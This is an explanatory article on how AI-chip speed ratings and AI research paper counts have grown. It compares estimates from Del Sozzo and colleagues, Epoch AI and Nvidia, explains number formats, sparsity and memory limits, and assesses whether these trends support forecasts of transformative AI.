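# Growth of AI-chip performance and AI research output, and what it shows about the speed of progress

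## The two trends and the argument built on them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data by doing very large amounts of arithmetic on chips built for the purpose. These chips have become much faster since the late 2000s, and the best are now rated at more than a quadrillion operations a second. Over the same period, the number of research papers published about AI each year has multiplied many times. People who think AI is advancing quickly often point to both trends, and some see them as a reason to expect systems that would transform the economy. Whether the trends support that expectation depends on what the figures count and on several assumptions about how faster chips would lead to economic change.

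### What an AI chip does

Most modern AI models are neural networks, which consist largely of adjustable numbers (weights) arranged in tables, or matrices. To process text, the computer turns each word or word fragment into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by one matrix after another. Each entry in the result is a sum of products. Multiplying one row of 8,000 numbers by one 8,000-by-8,000 matrix, a realistic size for a large language model, takes 64 million multiplications and about as many additions.

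An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for this arithmetic. The two best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others first designed for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). *How to Think About TPUs*, part of *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a TPU as basically a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. Nvidia added comparable matrix units, called Tensor Cores, to its GPUs in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which amounts to 64 multiply-and-add steps. An ordinary core on the same chip does one such step per tick.

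The fast memory matters because the arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do nearly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and move about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second. To keep all its arithmetic units busy, it has to do roughly 300 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two large matrices easily meets that condition because the chip uses each number many times. Two n-by-n matrices hold 2n² numbers, and multiplying them takes about 2n³ operations. Multiplying a single row by a matrix does not meet it, because the chip uses each number in the matrix only once. Utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that a real workload achieves, varies a good deal for reasons like this.

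### Petaflops and number formats

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed rather than the amount of work. Writers often use nearly identical abbreviations for the two. One petaflop per second is 10^15 FLOP/s. According to Indiana University's *Understand measures of supercomputer performance and storage system capacity*, a person would have to do one calculation every second for 31,688,765 years to match what a computer running at that speed does in one second.

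A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, or precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Scientific computing has traditionally used 64 bits (FP64). AI work has moved from 32 bits (FP32) to 16 (FP16 and a variant, BF16), and more recently to 8 and 4. Numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry and memory, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note.

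Using fewer bits makes numbers less exact. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's 4-bit format to a tiny ruler, since it can represent only fifteen values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make the format usable, the chip stores an extra scale for every block of sixteen numbers, which sets the range these values cover. If a manufacturer quoted a 16-bit speed for its old chip and quotes a 4-bit speed for its new one, it can show a fourfold gain from the format alone.

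Petaflop ratings are comparable only when they count operations in the same number format. IBM's Roadrunner, the first computer to pass a petaflop, reached 1.026 petaflop/s in 2008 on the benchmark that TOP500 (2008) uses to rank supercomputers. It drew 2,345 kilowatts and filled 278 refrigerator-sized racks, according to the Computer History Museum. A single accelerator now has a higher rating, but for lower-precision operations. Roadrunner's petaflop consisted of 64-bit operations, according to OSTI's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. Nvidia's datacenter chips remain far below a petaflop in that format, and their 64-bit speed has fallen since peaking in 2022 as the company gave more chip space to AI arithmetic.

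The term "petaflop chip" is ambiguous unless it comes with both the number format and the type of rating, dense or sparse. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. A dense rating is the speed when the chip processes every number, and a sparse rating is the higher speed with skipping. Nvidia's specification sheet for the H100 lists 1.979 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic "with sparsity", but *All About Rooflines*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the dense figure is 0.989, about one percent short of a petaflop. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, outside the matrix units, the H100 runs at around a fifteenth of its dense 16-bit speed.

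### What counts as research output

Research output here means the number of documents, which is commonly counted in three ways. One is to count preprints, which are papers that researchers post online themselves, often before other researchers have reviewed them. AI researchers mostly use a repository called arXiv, and anyone counting has to decide which of its subject categories are AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes seven: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, neural and evolutionary computing, robotics, and two categories for machine learning, one under computer science and one under statistics.

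In AI research, conferences matter more than journals. A submission is a paper that researchers send to a conference for review, and an accepted paper is a submission that the reviewers and organizers approve. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), for example, counts accepted papers at five large conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

The same work can appear in all three counts, and several times in one of them, since authors tend to resubmit rejected papers to the next conference. The number of preprints also rises when more researchers start posting them, even if nobody does more research, and the number of accepted papers depends partly on how many the organizers are willing to take.

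### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers usually describe both trends by a doubling time, the time that a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. Suppose the quantity grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is g^t times its starting value, so it has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking logarithms gives the doubling time T:

T = ln 2 / ln g, and in the other direction g = 2^(1/T).

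Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, so g = 2^(1/1.43) = 1.62, or growth of about 62% a year. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) gives a doubling time of roughly 23 months (1.92 years) for the number of AI papers posted on arXiv each month, so g = 2^(1/1.92) = 1.44, or about 44% a year. Compounded over ten years, the first rate multiplies a quantity by about 127 and the second by about 37.

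The same arithmetic helps compare growth claims stated in different terms. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that AI preprints grow tenfold every six years. That is 47% a year, or a doubling time of just under 22 months, which is close to the later estimate.

Researchers typically estimate such a rate from data by plotting the logarithm of the quantity against time and fitting a straight line, whose slope is ln g. The method yields one constant rate whether or not growth was steady. Growth in the chip data was not steady, because 16-bit hardware and then Tensor Cores together raised speed by roughly a factor of ten within a few years. Chip designers can make these changes only once, so a fitted rate that includes them may be a poor guide to the next decade.

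### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves much to judgment and added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would qualify:

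- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

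The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities. This is why Karnofsky preferred it to "artificial general intelligence".

The definition of transformative AI also sets a very high bar. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people thought the term meant something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business literature, which usually refers to a far smaller change. He plotted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

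Other writers use the word more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes separating three levels of change. A technology can irreversibly alter one important domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. It can spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it can change the character of civilization, as farming and industry did. Karnofsky had the third level in mind, and evidence that AI is spreading through the economy as electricity did would not be evidence for change at that level.

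### The argument in four steps

The case for getting from chips and papers to transformative AI goes as follows:

1. AI chips get faster.
2. AI developers therefore use more computing power.
3. More computing power and more research yield more capable models.
4. Capability that keeps growing at this rate becomes transformative.

Manufacturers' specifications and timed tests on real AI work are both relevant to the claim about chips. The tests matter because specifications give a theoretical peak speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, treats peak speed as a useful upper bound and notes that real workloads typically reach only a fraction of it.

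Growth in computing power depends on more than faster chips. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the product of the number of chips, the rated speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice (utilization), and the training time. Ten thousand chips of one petaflop/s each, running for 90 days at 40% utilization, do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can raise that total by buying more chips, even if the chips don't improve. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put the growth of training compute at four to five times a year and the gain in cost-effectiveness of leading chips at 30% a year. On those figures, better value for money accounts for a factor of 1.3 a year, and the remaining factor of three or more has to come from elsewhere, largely from higher spending. The evidence consists of estimates of training compute for particular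 models and of the world's stock of AI chips, which analysts often add up in H100-equivalents (one unit is the rated computing power of one H100).

The third step of the argument uses papers as a stand-in for research. Research can make models better through algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Counting papers does not measure how much algorithmic progress a given year's research produced, so studies of what the papers contain are relevant, as are experiments that vary the method and the computing power separately. The main evidence on computing power is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its compute. Two direct measures of capability that recur in the debate also bear on this step. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks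 into one score per model. The time horizon, used by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Nobody has yet seen the final step, in which AI causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. For now it can only be studied through economic models and forecasts, which depend heavily on what their makers assume about how capability turns into production.

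The phrase "at this rate" may also mislead. Chip speed growing at 62% a year does not imply capability growing at 62% a year, because the two have no common unit. Scaling laws typically take the form of a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the error by the same proportion. If the exponent were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut that part by only about a fifth. The formula doesn't show whether that reduction would make a model slightly better or much more useful. Karnofsky himself gave hardware trends little weight in 2016. He thought computers might already have matched the processing power of a human brain, but after reviewing the subject he concluded that this had "very limited relevance" for forecasting what AI could do.

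### Inputs, activity and results

Much confusion about the speed of AI progress comes from mixing up inputs, activity and results. Chips, computing power and researchers' working hours are inputs. The number of papers is a measure of activity, meaning work that people did and wrote up. Capability and economic effect are results.

An input can grow quickly while results grow slowly, if each further unit adds less than the one before. Results can also grow faster than an input, since algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the same chips. Counts of activity are the hardest to interpret. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* links the rise in accepted papers to investment, a larger community of researchers and easier access to publishing. All three could increase the number of papers without increasing discoveries per researcher, or even total discoveries.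 Yet *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* calls the rate at which preprints appear "Innovation Speed", which treats activity as a result.

It is easy to make the same mistake with chip speed. After Roadrunner passed the petaflop mark, its chief engineer, Don Grice, said "it's really what you can do with that number", according to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*.

A model can become much better at a benchmark without much effect on the economy, because firms first have to find uses for it, trust it and reorganize work around it. Karnofsky's definition is based on economic and social effects, so a rising capability score is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion, although it is more relevant than a chip rating or a paper count.

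## Chip speed in manufacturers' specifications

The speed on a chip's specification sheet comes from a calculation, and nobody has to run the chip to get it. The manufacturer multiplies the number of arithmetic units by the operations each unit does per tick of the clock, and then by the number of ticks per second. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has 640 Tensor Cores, and each does 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick. Each step counts as two operations and the clock runs at up to 1.53 billion ticks a second, so the 16-bit rating is 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 × 10^9, or about 125 teraflop/s. (A teraflop is 10^12 operations, a thousandth of a petaflop.)

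The "up to" in these ratings matters because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a chip can hold its top clock speed only for a limited time before it gets too hot. Most long-run estimates of chip progress still use ratings because they exist for every Nvidia datacenter chip since 2007, while no AI benchmark covers the whole period.

### Nvidia's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out gaming cards and Nvidia's "superchips", which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. They had to infer some values for recent chips because Nvidia now publishes less detail. For each quantity, they fitted one constant growth rate to all the chips and another to a set of 18, the fastest chip of each year for which they could find a price.

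| Quantity | All chips: growth a year (doubling time) | Fastest of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 62.3% (1.43 years) | 68.7% (1.32 years) |
| 32-bit speed, dense | 51.4% (1.67 years) | about 58% (1.5 years) |
| Launch price | 14.8% (5.03 years) | 22.7% (3.39 years) |
| Rated power | 4.6% (15 years) | 8.6% (8.45 years) |

Sparse ratings add roughly ten percentage points to the speed figures for all chips and shorten the doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic to 1.27 years.

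Speed follows its trend much more closely than price or power does. Across all the chips, the fitted line accounts for 91% of the variation in 16-bit speed (on a logarithmic scale), but only 54% of the variation in price and 16% of the variation in power. Power hardly follows a trend in the full set because a standard expansion card can take only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 chips are rated between 200 and 300 watts. The fastest chips exceed this limit by using special power supplies and cooling. The C870 was rated at 171 watts, and the B300 is rated at about 1,100.

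Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its best chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. These prices ranged from $1,300 to $55,000, and the researchers did not adjust them for inflation. Large customers also negotiate their own deals, so a company that buys tens of thousands of chips may well pay quite a different price.

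With that caveat, if speed grows by a factor of 1.623 a year and price by 1.148, speed per dollar grows by 1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41, or 41% a year. Fitting speed per dollar directly gives almost the same answer, 40.8%. Speed per watt has improved faster, at 55.4% a year for the fastest chips. Chip purchases may therefore make up a growing share of the cost of computing, and electricity a shrinking share, although Del Sozzo and colleagues say this still needs to be confirmed.

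None of this applies to 64-bit arithmetic. Among Nvidia's datacenter chips, 64-bit speed grew by 40% a year in those with many 64-bit units and by 20% in those with few. Nvidia's best chips used to have many, but the B300 has few, and its 64-bit speed is under 2 teraflop/s, against 67 for the H100 of 2022. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, chose differently, and its MI355X, from the same year as the B300, has a 64-bit rating 63 times that of the B300. A climate modeller who bought only Nvidia's latest chips would have seen a large loss of speed over those three years, while AI developers saw a large gain.

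### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed grows by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Over ten years, this growth multiplies speed by about 22, compared with 127 at 62% a year.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI's data cover about 170 devices from many makers, including gaming cards such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4070 and small chips such as Meta's MTIA v1. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to devices that few people use for AI. The fitted line gives a modest chip the same weight as a flagship, so modest chips from recent years pull down the end of the line.

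The treatment of Tensor Cores matters more. Epoch AI keeps the speed of a chip's ordinary arithmetic units and the speed of its matrix units as separate series, while Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to the matrix units as soon as a chip has them. The effect shows up clearly in two chips from Epoch AI's table, the P100 of 2016 and the H100 of 2022. The 16-bit speed of the ordinary units rose from about 21 to about 130 teraflop/s, or 36% a year, which happens to match Epoch AI's overall trend. If the series switches to Tensor Cores, it ends at 990 teraflop/s instead, and growth comes out at about 90% a year. (Epoch AI's separation is not complete, since its table gives the B200, a chip from 2024, the same 2,200 teraflop/s under both headings.)

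From 2020 onwards, Del Sozzo and colleagues count a format called TF32 as 32-bit, although it uses only 19 bits. The B300 reaches 1,125 teraflop/s in TF32 but only about 80 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Measured from the 0.35 teraflop/s of 2007, growth is 57% a year with the TF32 figure and 35% with the ordinary 32-bit figure. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, which is also 35% a year. Most of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from counting TF32 as 32-bit.

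Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of unit in one series because they compete for space on the chip, so a designer who adds one has to give up some of the other. That seems right for describing the past, because AI developers did get the extra speed. The separate series is safer for forecasting, since designers can introduce Tensor Cores only once. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI treats the gain from the new formats as a one-time gain, separate from the trend, and estimates that Tensor Cores working on 16-bit numbers are on average about eight times as fast as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit units.

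The choice of series also matters less to a buyer than these growth rates suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar grew 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit, while Epoch AI finds 30% for both.

The economists Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto, whose work Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, found even slower growth in speed, at 23% a year. They included laptop and desktop GPUs and left out the matrix units, so their figure is a poor guide to the chips that AI developers buy.

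### Huang's law and where the gains came from

Nvidia itself claims much faster progress. "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips are improving faster than Moore's law suggests. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Huang's law has no settled wording. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* traces one popular version to the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims, who wrote in 2020 that AI chips more than double in performance every two years. That requires growth of only a little over 41% a year.

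In a 2024 keynote, Huang himself put the gain at a thousandfold in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138% a year. His figure compares the P100's 19 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic with the B200's 20,000 in sparse 4-bit arithmetic. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 is about 118 times as fast as the P100, a gain of 82% a year. That gain still includes the one-time jump from adding Tensor Cores.

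In a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), plotted the speeds of seven chips, from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion. Speed increased roughly a thousandfold in ten years, or doubled every year. He attributed the gain to four sources: about 16× from number formats, 12.5× from complex instructions, 2.5× from the manufacturing process and 2× from sparsity. These factors are clearly rounded, and they multiply to exactly 1,000.

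The number format changed from 32 bits to 8. This fourfold cut in bits can yield a sixteenfold gain because the circuit for multiplying two numbers shrinks with roughly the square of their length. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules of energy, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. This source of gains will run out fairly soon. Nvidia has already gone from 8 bits to 4, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. Dally was more hopeful about making better use of the remaining bits. In his comparison, spacing 4-bit values logarithmically instead of evenly cut the worst error from 33% to 9%. Better spacing could make 4-bit numbers usable for more work, but it would not produce another sixteenfold gain.

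"Complex instructions" mainly means Tensor Cores. Before a chip does arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 2,000%. A Tensor Core instruction covers a whole block of a matrix, which brings the overhead down to 22% for 16-bit numbers and 16% for 8-bit integers. Cutting overhead further would gain very little, since removing the remaining 16% would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.16.

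Sparsity, which lets chips skip some of the numbers in a calculation, has doubled their rated speed once. Skipping a larger share could double it again, and Dally listed this among the directions for future work. But only models that still work well when most of their weights are zero would benefit.

The manufacturing process is the source of speed gains closest to Moore's law and has the longest record of repeating, but it contributed a factor of only 2.5 over ten years, which is less than 10% a year. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, Merritt describes a shift from relying on the physics of ever smaller chips to inventing new ingredients for each processor. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the curve, because continuing the trend now depends on inventions nobody has made yet.

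A later version of Dally's slide, available from the National Academies, extends the series to the B200 and shows a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. The B200's rating is five times the H100's. According to the slide's revised factors, halving the number of bits accounts for 2× of that, doubling the area of silicon for another 2×, and better manufacturing for about 1.2×. Nvidia can keep adding silicon as long as customers will pay for it and can supply the power. But putting two pieces of silicon in one package does not obviously make computing cheaper, since a customer could have bought two smaller chips instead.

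### From the V100 to the B300

The choice of measure can change a growth rate by a factor of three or more, even for a single pair of chips. The V100 is rated at 125 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI lists the B300, released eight years later, at 2,500 teraflop/s in the same format, while Del Sozzo and colleagues give 2,250 in 16-bit and 14,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. The B300 consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) that work as one GPU, and it draws about 1,100 watts, compared with 300 for the V100. The table uses Epoch AI's 16-bit figure.

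| What the comparison counts | Gain | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of the whole chip | 20× | 45% | 1.9 years |
| V100 in 16-bit, B300 in 4-bit | 112× | 80% | 1.2 years |
| 16-bit speed per die | 10× | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | about 5× | about 23% | about 3.4 years |

US export controls limit a chip's "total processing performance", a measure that can also be used to compare chips across number formats. It is the chip's dense speed in teraflop/s multiplied by the number of bits, using whichever format gives the highest result. The V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000 and the B300 scores 14,000 × 4 = 56,000, a gain of 28 times, or 52% a year. The B300's score still benefits from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, but the shorter numbers themselves no longer count as a gain, so this seems a fairer summary than the 112×.

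The growth rate depends just as much on the start year. Starting one year earlier, with the P100, raises the growth of 16-bit speed to 70% a year, because the period then includes the introduction of Tensor Cores. Starting with the A100 of 2020 gives 52%, and starting with the H100 gives 36%. Selective comparisons can widen the range further, from about 17% a year for speed per watt since the H100 to 106% a year between the P100's 16-bit speed and the B300's 4-bit speed.

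In the argument that faster chips will lead to transformative AI, the best measure of speed depends on what limits developers. Speed per dollar matters most if they are short of money, and speed per watt if they are short of electricity. A whole package's rated speed matters less because developers can connect more packages, although using fewer, faster ones is simpler.

Google's chips provide a useful check because they have had matrix units for as long as Epoch AI's table covers them, so their growth includes no Tensor Core jump. Their 16-bit rating rose from 45 teraflop/s for the TPU v2 in 2017 to about 920 for the TPU v6e in 2024, or 54% a year. Nvidia's rose 51% a year over the same period, from the V100 to the B200. So about 50% a year looks like a reasonable growth rate for the best chips since 2017, using the same number format throughout and not adjusting for price, power or the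 number of dies.

### The first petaflop chips

The date chips passed a petaflop/s also depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 passed 10^15 operations a second in 2020, but only with integers of 8 bits or fewer, and at 8 bits only with sparsity. The H100 passed that speed in 2022 with dense 8-bit numbers, and with 16-bit numbers only with sparsity. Nvidia's first chips to pass it in dense 16-bit arithmetic were the B100 and B200 in 2024. Two competitors in Epoch AI's table did so earlier: the Chinese company Biren with its BR100 in August 2022 (at almost exactly one petaflop/s) and AMD with the MI300X in December 2023.

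Nvidia's B200 was also the company's first chip to pass one petaflop/s in dense TF32. Dally's slides list the H100 at one petaflop/s in that format, but this must be the sparse rating, since the dense one is about half as high. No chip in Epoch AI's table or in Nvidia's current range is close to one petaflop/s in 64-bit or ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The possible dates therefore range from 2020 to some time in the future. The date a chip passes one petaflop is of little use as evidence about the speed of progress, because the threshold is an arbitrary round number.

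### Rubin and the chips planned after it

Nvidia announced its current flagship, Rubin, on 5 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), Nvidia said Rubin had five times the inference performance (performance when running a finished model) of Blackwell, the previous generation. Nvidia now lists Rubin as in full production and marks which of its ratings are dense and which are sparse. The table compares Rubin's ratings with those for the B300 from Del Sozzo and colleagues and from Epoch AI, in petaflop/s.

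| Format | B300 | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | – | 50 | – |
| 4-bit, dense | 14 | 35 | 2.5× |
| 8-bit floating-point, dense | 4.5 | 17.5 | 3.9× |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.6× |

The claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell compares Rubin's sparse rating of 50 petaflop/s with 10 petaflop/s for Blackwell, which appears to be the B200's dense rating. The B200's sparse rating is 20 petaflop/s, so Rubin is 2.5 times as fast when both ratings are sparse. When both are dense, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 and 2.5 times as fast as the B300, the more recent Blackwell chip.

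The 16-bit gain of 1.6× in about a year is close to the long-run trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The 8-bit gain is far above that trend, which contradicts an assumption in their study. They did not analyse 8-bit and 4-bit speeds because halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the 16-bit trend should represent them too. But Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia seems to be giving the shorter formats a growing share of the chip, much as it earlier favoured 16-bit arithmetic over 64-bit. A trend in 16-bit speed may therefore understate progress for developers who can work in 8 bits, while a trend in 4-bit speed would overstate it for anyone who can't work in 4 bits.

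Formats can also go out of favour. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* puts Rubin's speed with 8-bit integers, as opposed to 8-bit floating-point numbers, at 250 trillion operations a second. The H100's dense rating in the same format was about 1,980 trillion, though this does not mean that Rubin is slower for AI work. Dally labelled the vertical axis of his chart with this format. Taken strictly, that label would put Rubin slightly below a chip that he plotted before the A100. A single line on a chart may therefore mean little if its label stays the same while designers' priorities change.

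Rubin partly reverses the decline in 64-bit speed. Nvidia lists it at 33 teraflop/s, many times the B300's speed but only half the H100's.

Ratings can change between announcement and production. Tom's Hardware reported a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin, and Nvidia's specification now lists 19.2. The unit of counting has also changed. Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputing hardware, records that the Rubin rack was called NVL144 before Nvidia returned to NVL72 in January 2026. The rack holds 72 GPUs with two dies each, so NVL144 fits a count of dies and NVL72 a count of packages. Anyone who compares "speed per GPU" across announcements has to check whether "GPU" means a die or a package.

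Other makers' best chips are in the same range as Nvidia's or somewhat behind. AMD's MI355X, from 2025, is rated 12% faster than Nvidia's B300 in 16-bit arithmetic but uses about 27% more power, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. They conclude that AMD has narrowed the gap but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software remains ahead. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 920, dated October 2025, at 0.9 petaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, though Del Sozzo and colleagues name an older Huawei model, the Ascend 910C, as the best Chinese-made AI chip. Either way, Huawei's 16-bit ratings are roughly at the level of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Google's newest chip in Epoch AI's table, the TPU v6e from 2024, is also at about that level, but Google has released faster TPUs since.

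The timing of Nvidia's next step, Rubin Ultra, is uncertain. Nvidia said in July 2026 that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026) that Huang had not addressed rumours of a delay from 2027 to 2028 for the Kyber racks that Nvidia plans to use for Rubin Ultra. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) describes Rubin Ultra as a four-die GPU. If so, Rubin Ultra could double Rubin's rating without any improvement in the dies.

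Rubin HPC, a related chip for scientific computing, is due in 2028. Nvidia has announced that it will have more than 50,000 ordinary arithmetic cores, compared with 28,672 on Rubin. Tom's Hardware reasons that so many cores must also need more dies. Nvidia has not yet announced the chip's speed in 64-bit arithmetic.

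## Chip speed measured on real AI work

On real work, a chip's arithmetic units often have to wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for the software to start the next step. A chip may therefore run at less than 1% of its rated speed on one task and more than 40% on another.

### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the effect of memory with the roofline rule:

achievable FLOP/s = the lesser of rated FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations done per byte moved)

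If you plot achievable speed against operations per byte, the line rises and then levels off. Suppose a chip has a dense 16-bit rating of 2,250 teraflop/s, which Del Sozzo and colleagues give for Nvidia's B300, and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second. (The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *InferenceX Articles*, gives 64 terabytes a second for a server with eight B200s, or 8 per chip.) The two limits meet at 2,250 / 8, or about 281 operations per byte. Below that point, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so a higher rating makes no difference.

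Suppose this chip runs a language model with 70 billion weights in 16-bit format. The model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and every token requires all the weights. They take up 140 gigabytes, so reading them from memory takes 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds. (Epoch AI's higher rating of 2,500 teraflop/s gives nearly the same result.) The chip therefore reaches about 0.4% of its rated speed and can write at most 57 tokens a second. Doubling its rated speed would save 0.03 milliseconds per token.

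Serving many users at once changes this, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. The table assumes that the chip reads and computes at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed.

| Users at once | Reading weights | Computing | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 0.06 ms | 57 | 57 |
| 64 | 17.5 ms | 4 ms | 57 | 3,700 |
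| 281 | 17.5 ms | 17.5 ms | 57 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 17.5 ms | 62 ms | 16 | 16,000 |

Up to 281 users, each extra user adds almost no delay. Beyond that, the chip is already running at its rated speed, so extra users only slow each other down.

Real systems do worse than this because the chip also has to read a record of each user's conversation so far, and users can't share that reading. In the coding and office sessions of a recent benchmark, Nvidia found that the median conversation was about 30,000 tokens long at the model's first response and 200,000 by its 300th. If the record takes a third of a megabyte per token, a 30,000-token conversation takes 10 gigabytes and adds 1.25 milliseconds to every step for each user. A B200 with 192 gigabytes of memory would have room for the weights and only five such records. Companies therefore spread large models over many chips, and the connections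 between the chips become another limit.

Actual speed can fall far below even the limit set by memory bandwidth. On a server with eight B200s, the model GLM-5 in 4-bit format has to read about 21 gigabytes per token, so the bandwidth would allow 3,047 tokens a second for a single user. The fastest result that SemiAnalysis lists for conventional software is 256 tokens a second. Most of the gap comes from delays in starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs on the chip. TileRT, which replaces them with one program that runs continuously, reached 494 tokens a second in 8-bit format on the same kind of server. With longer prompts, it was three times as fast on B200s as the best conventional 8-bit result on the newer B300. Better software therefore improved response speed more than a newer chip did in this case, although TileRT serves only one request at a time.

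### Memory bandwidth and future gains

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth across Nvidia's datacenter chips has grown by 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.41 years, while 16-bit speed has doubled every 1.43 years. For the fastest chip of each year, bandwidth doubled every 2.68 years. Part of this growth came from a switch in 2016 to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which more than doubled the previous generation's best bandwidth.

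The ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth has therefore grown by 32.5% a year. If that continued for ten years, a chip would need roughly 4,700 operations per byte to stay busy instead of 281, about 17 times as many. Work that uses each number many times, such as training, could still benefit from the extra arithmetic, but high-speed text generation for a few users would get faster only about as quickly as bandwidth grew.

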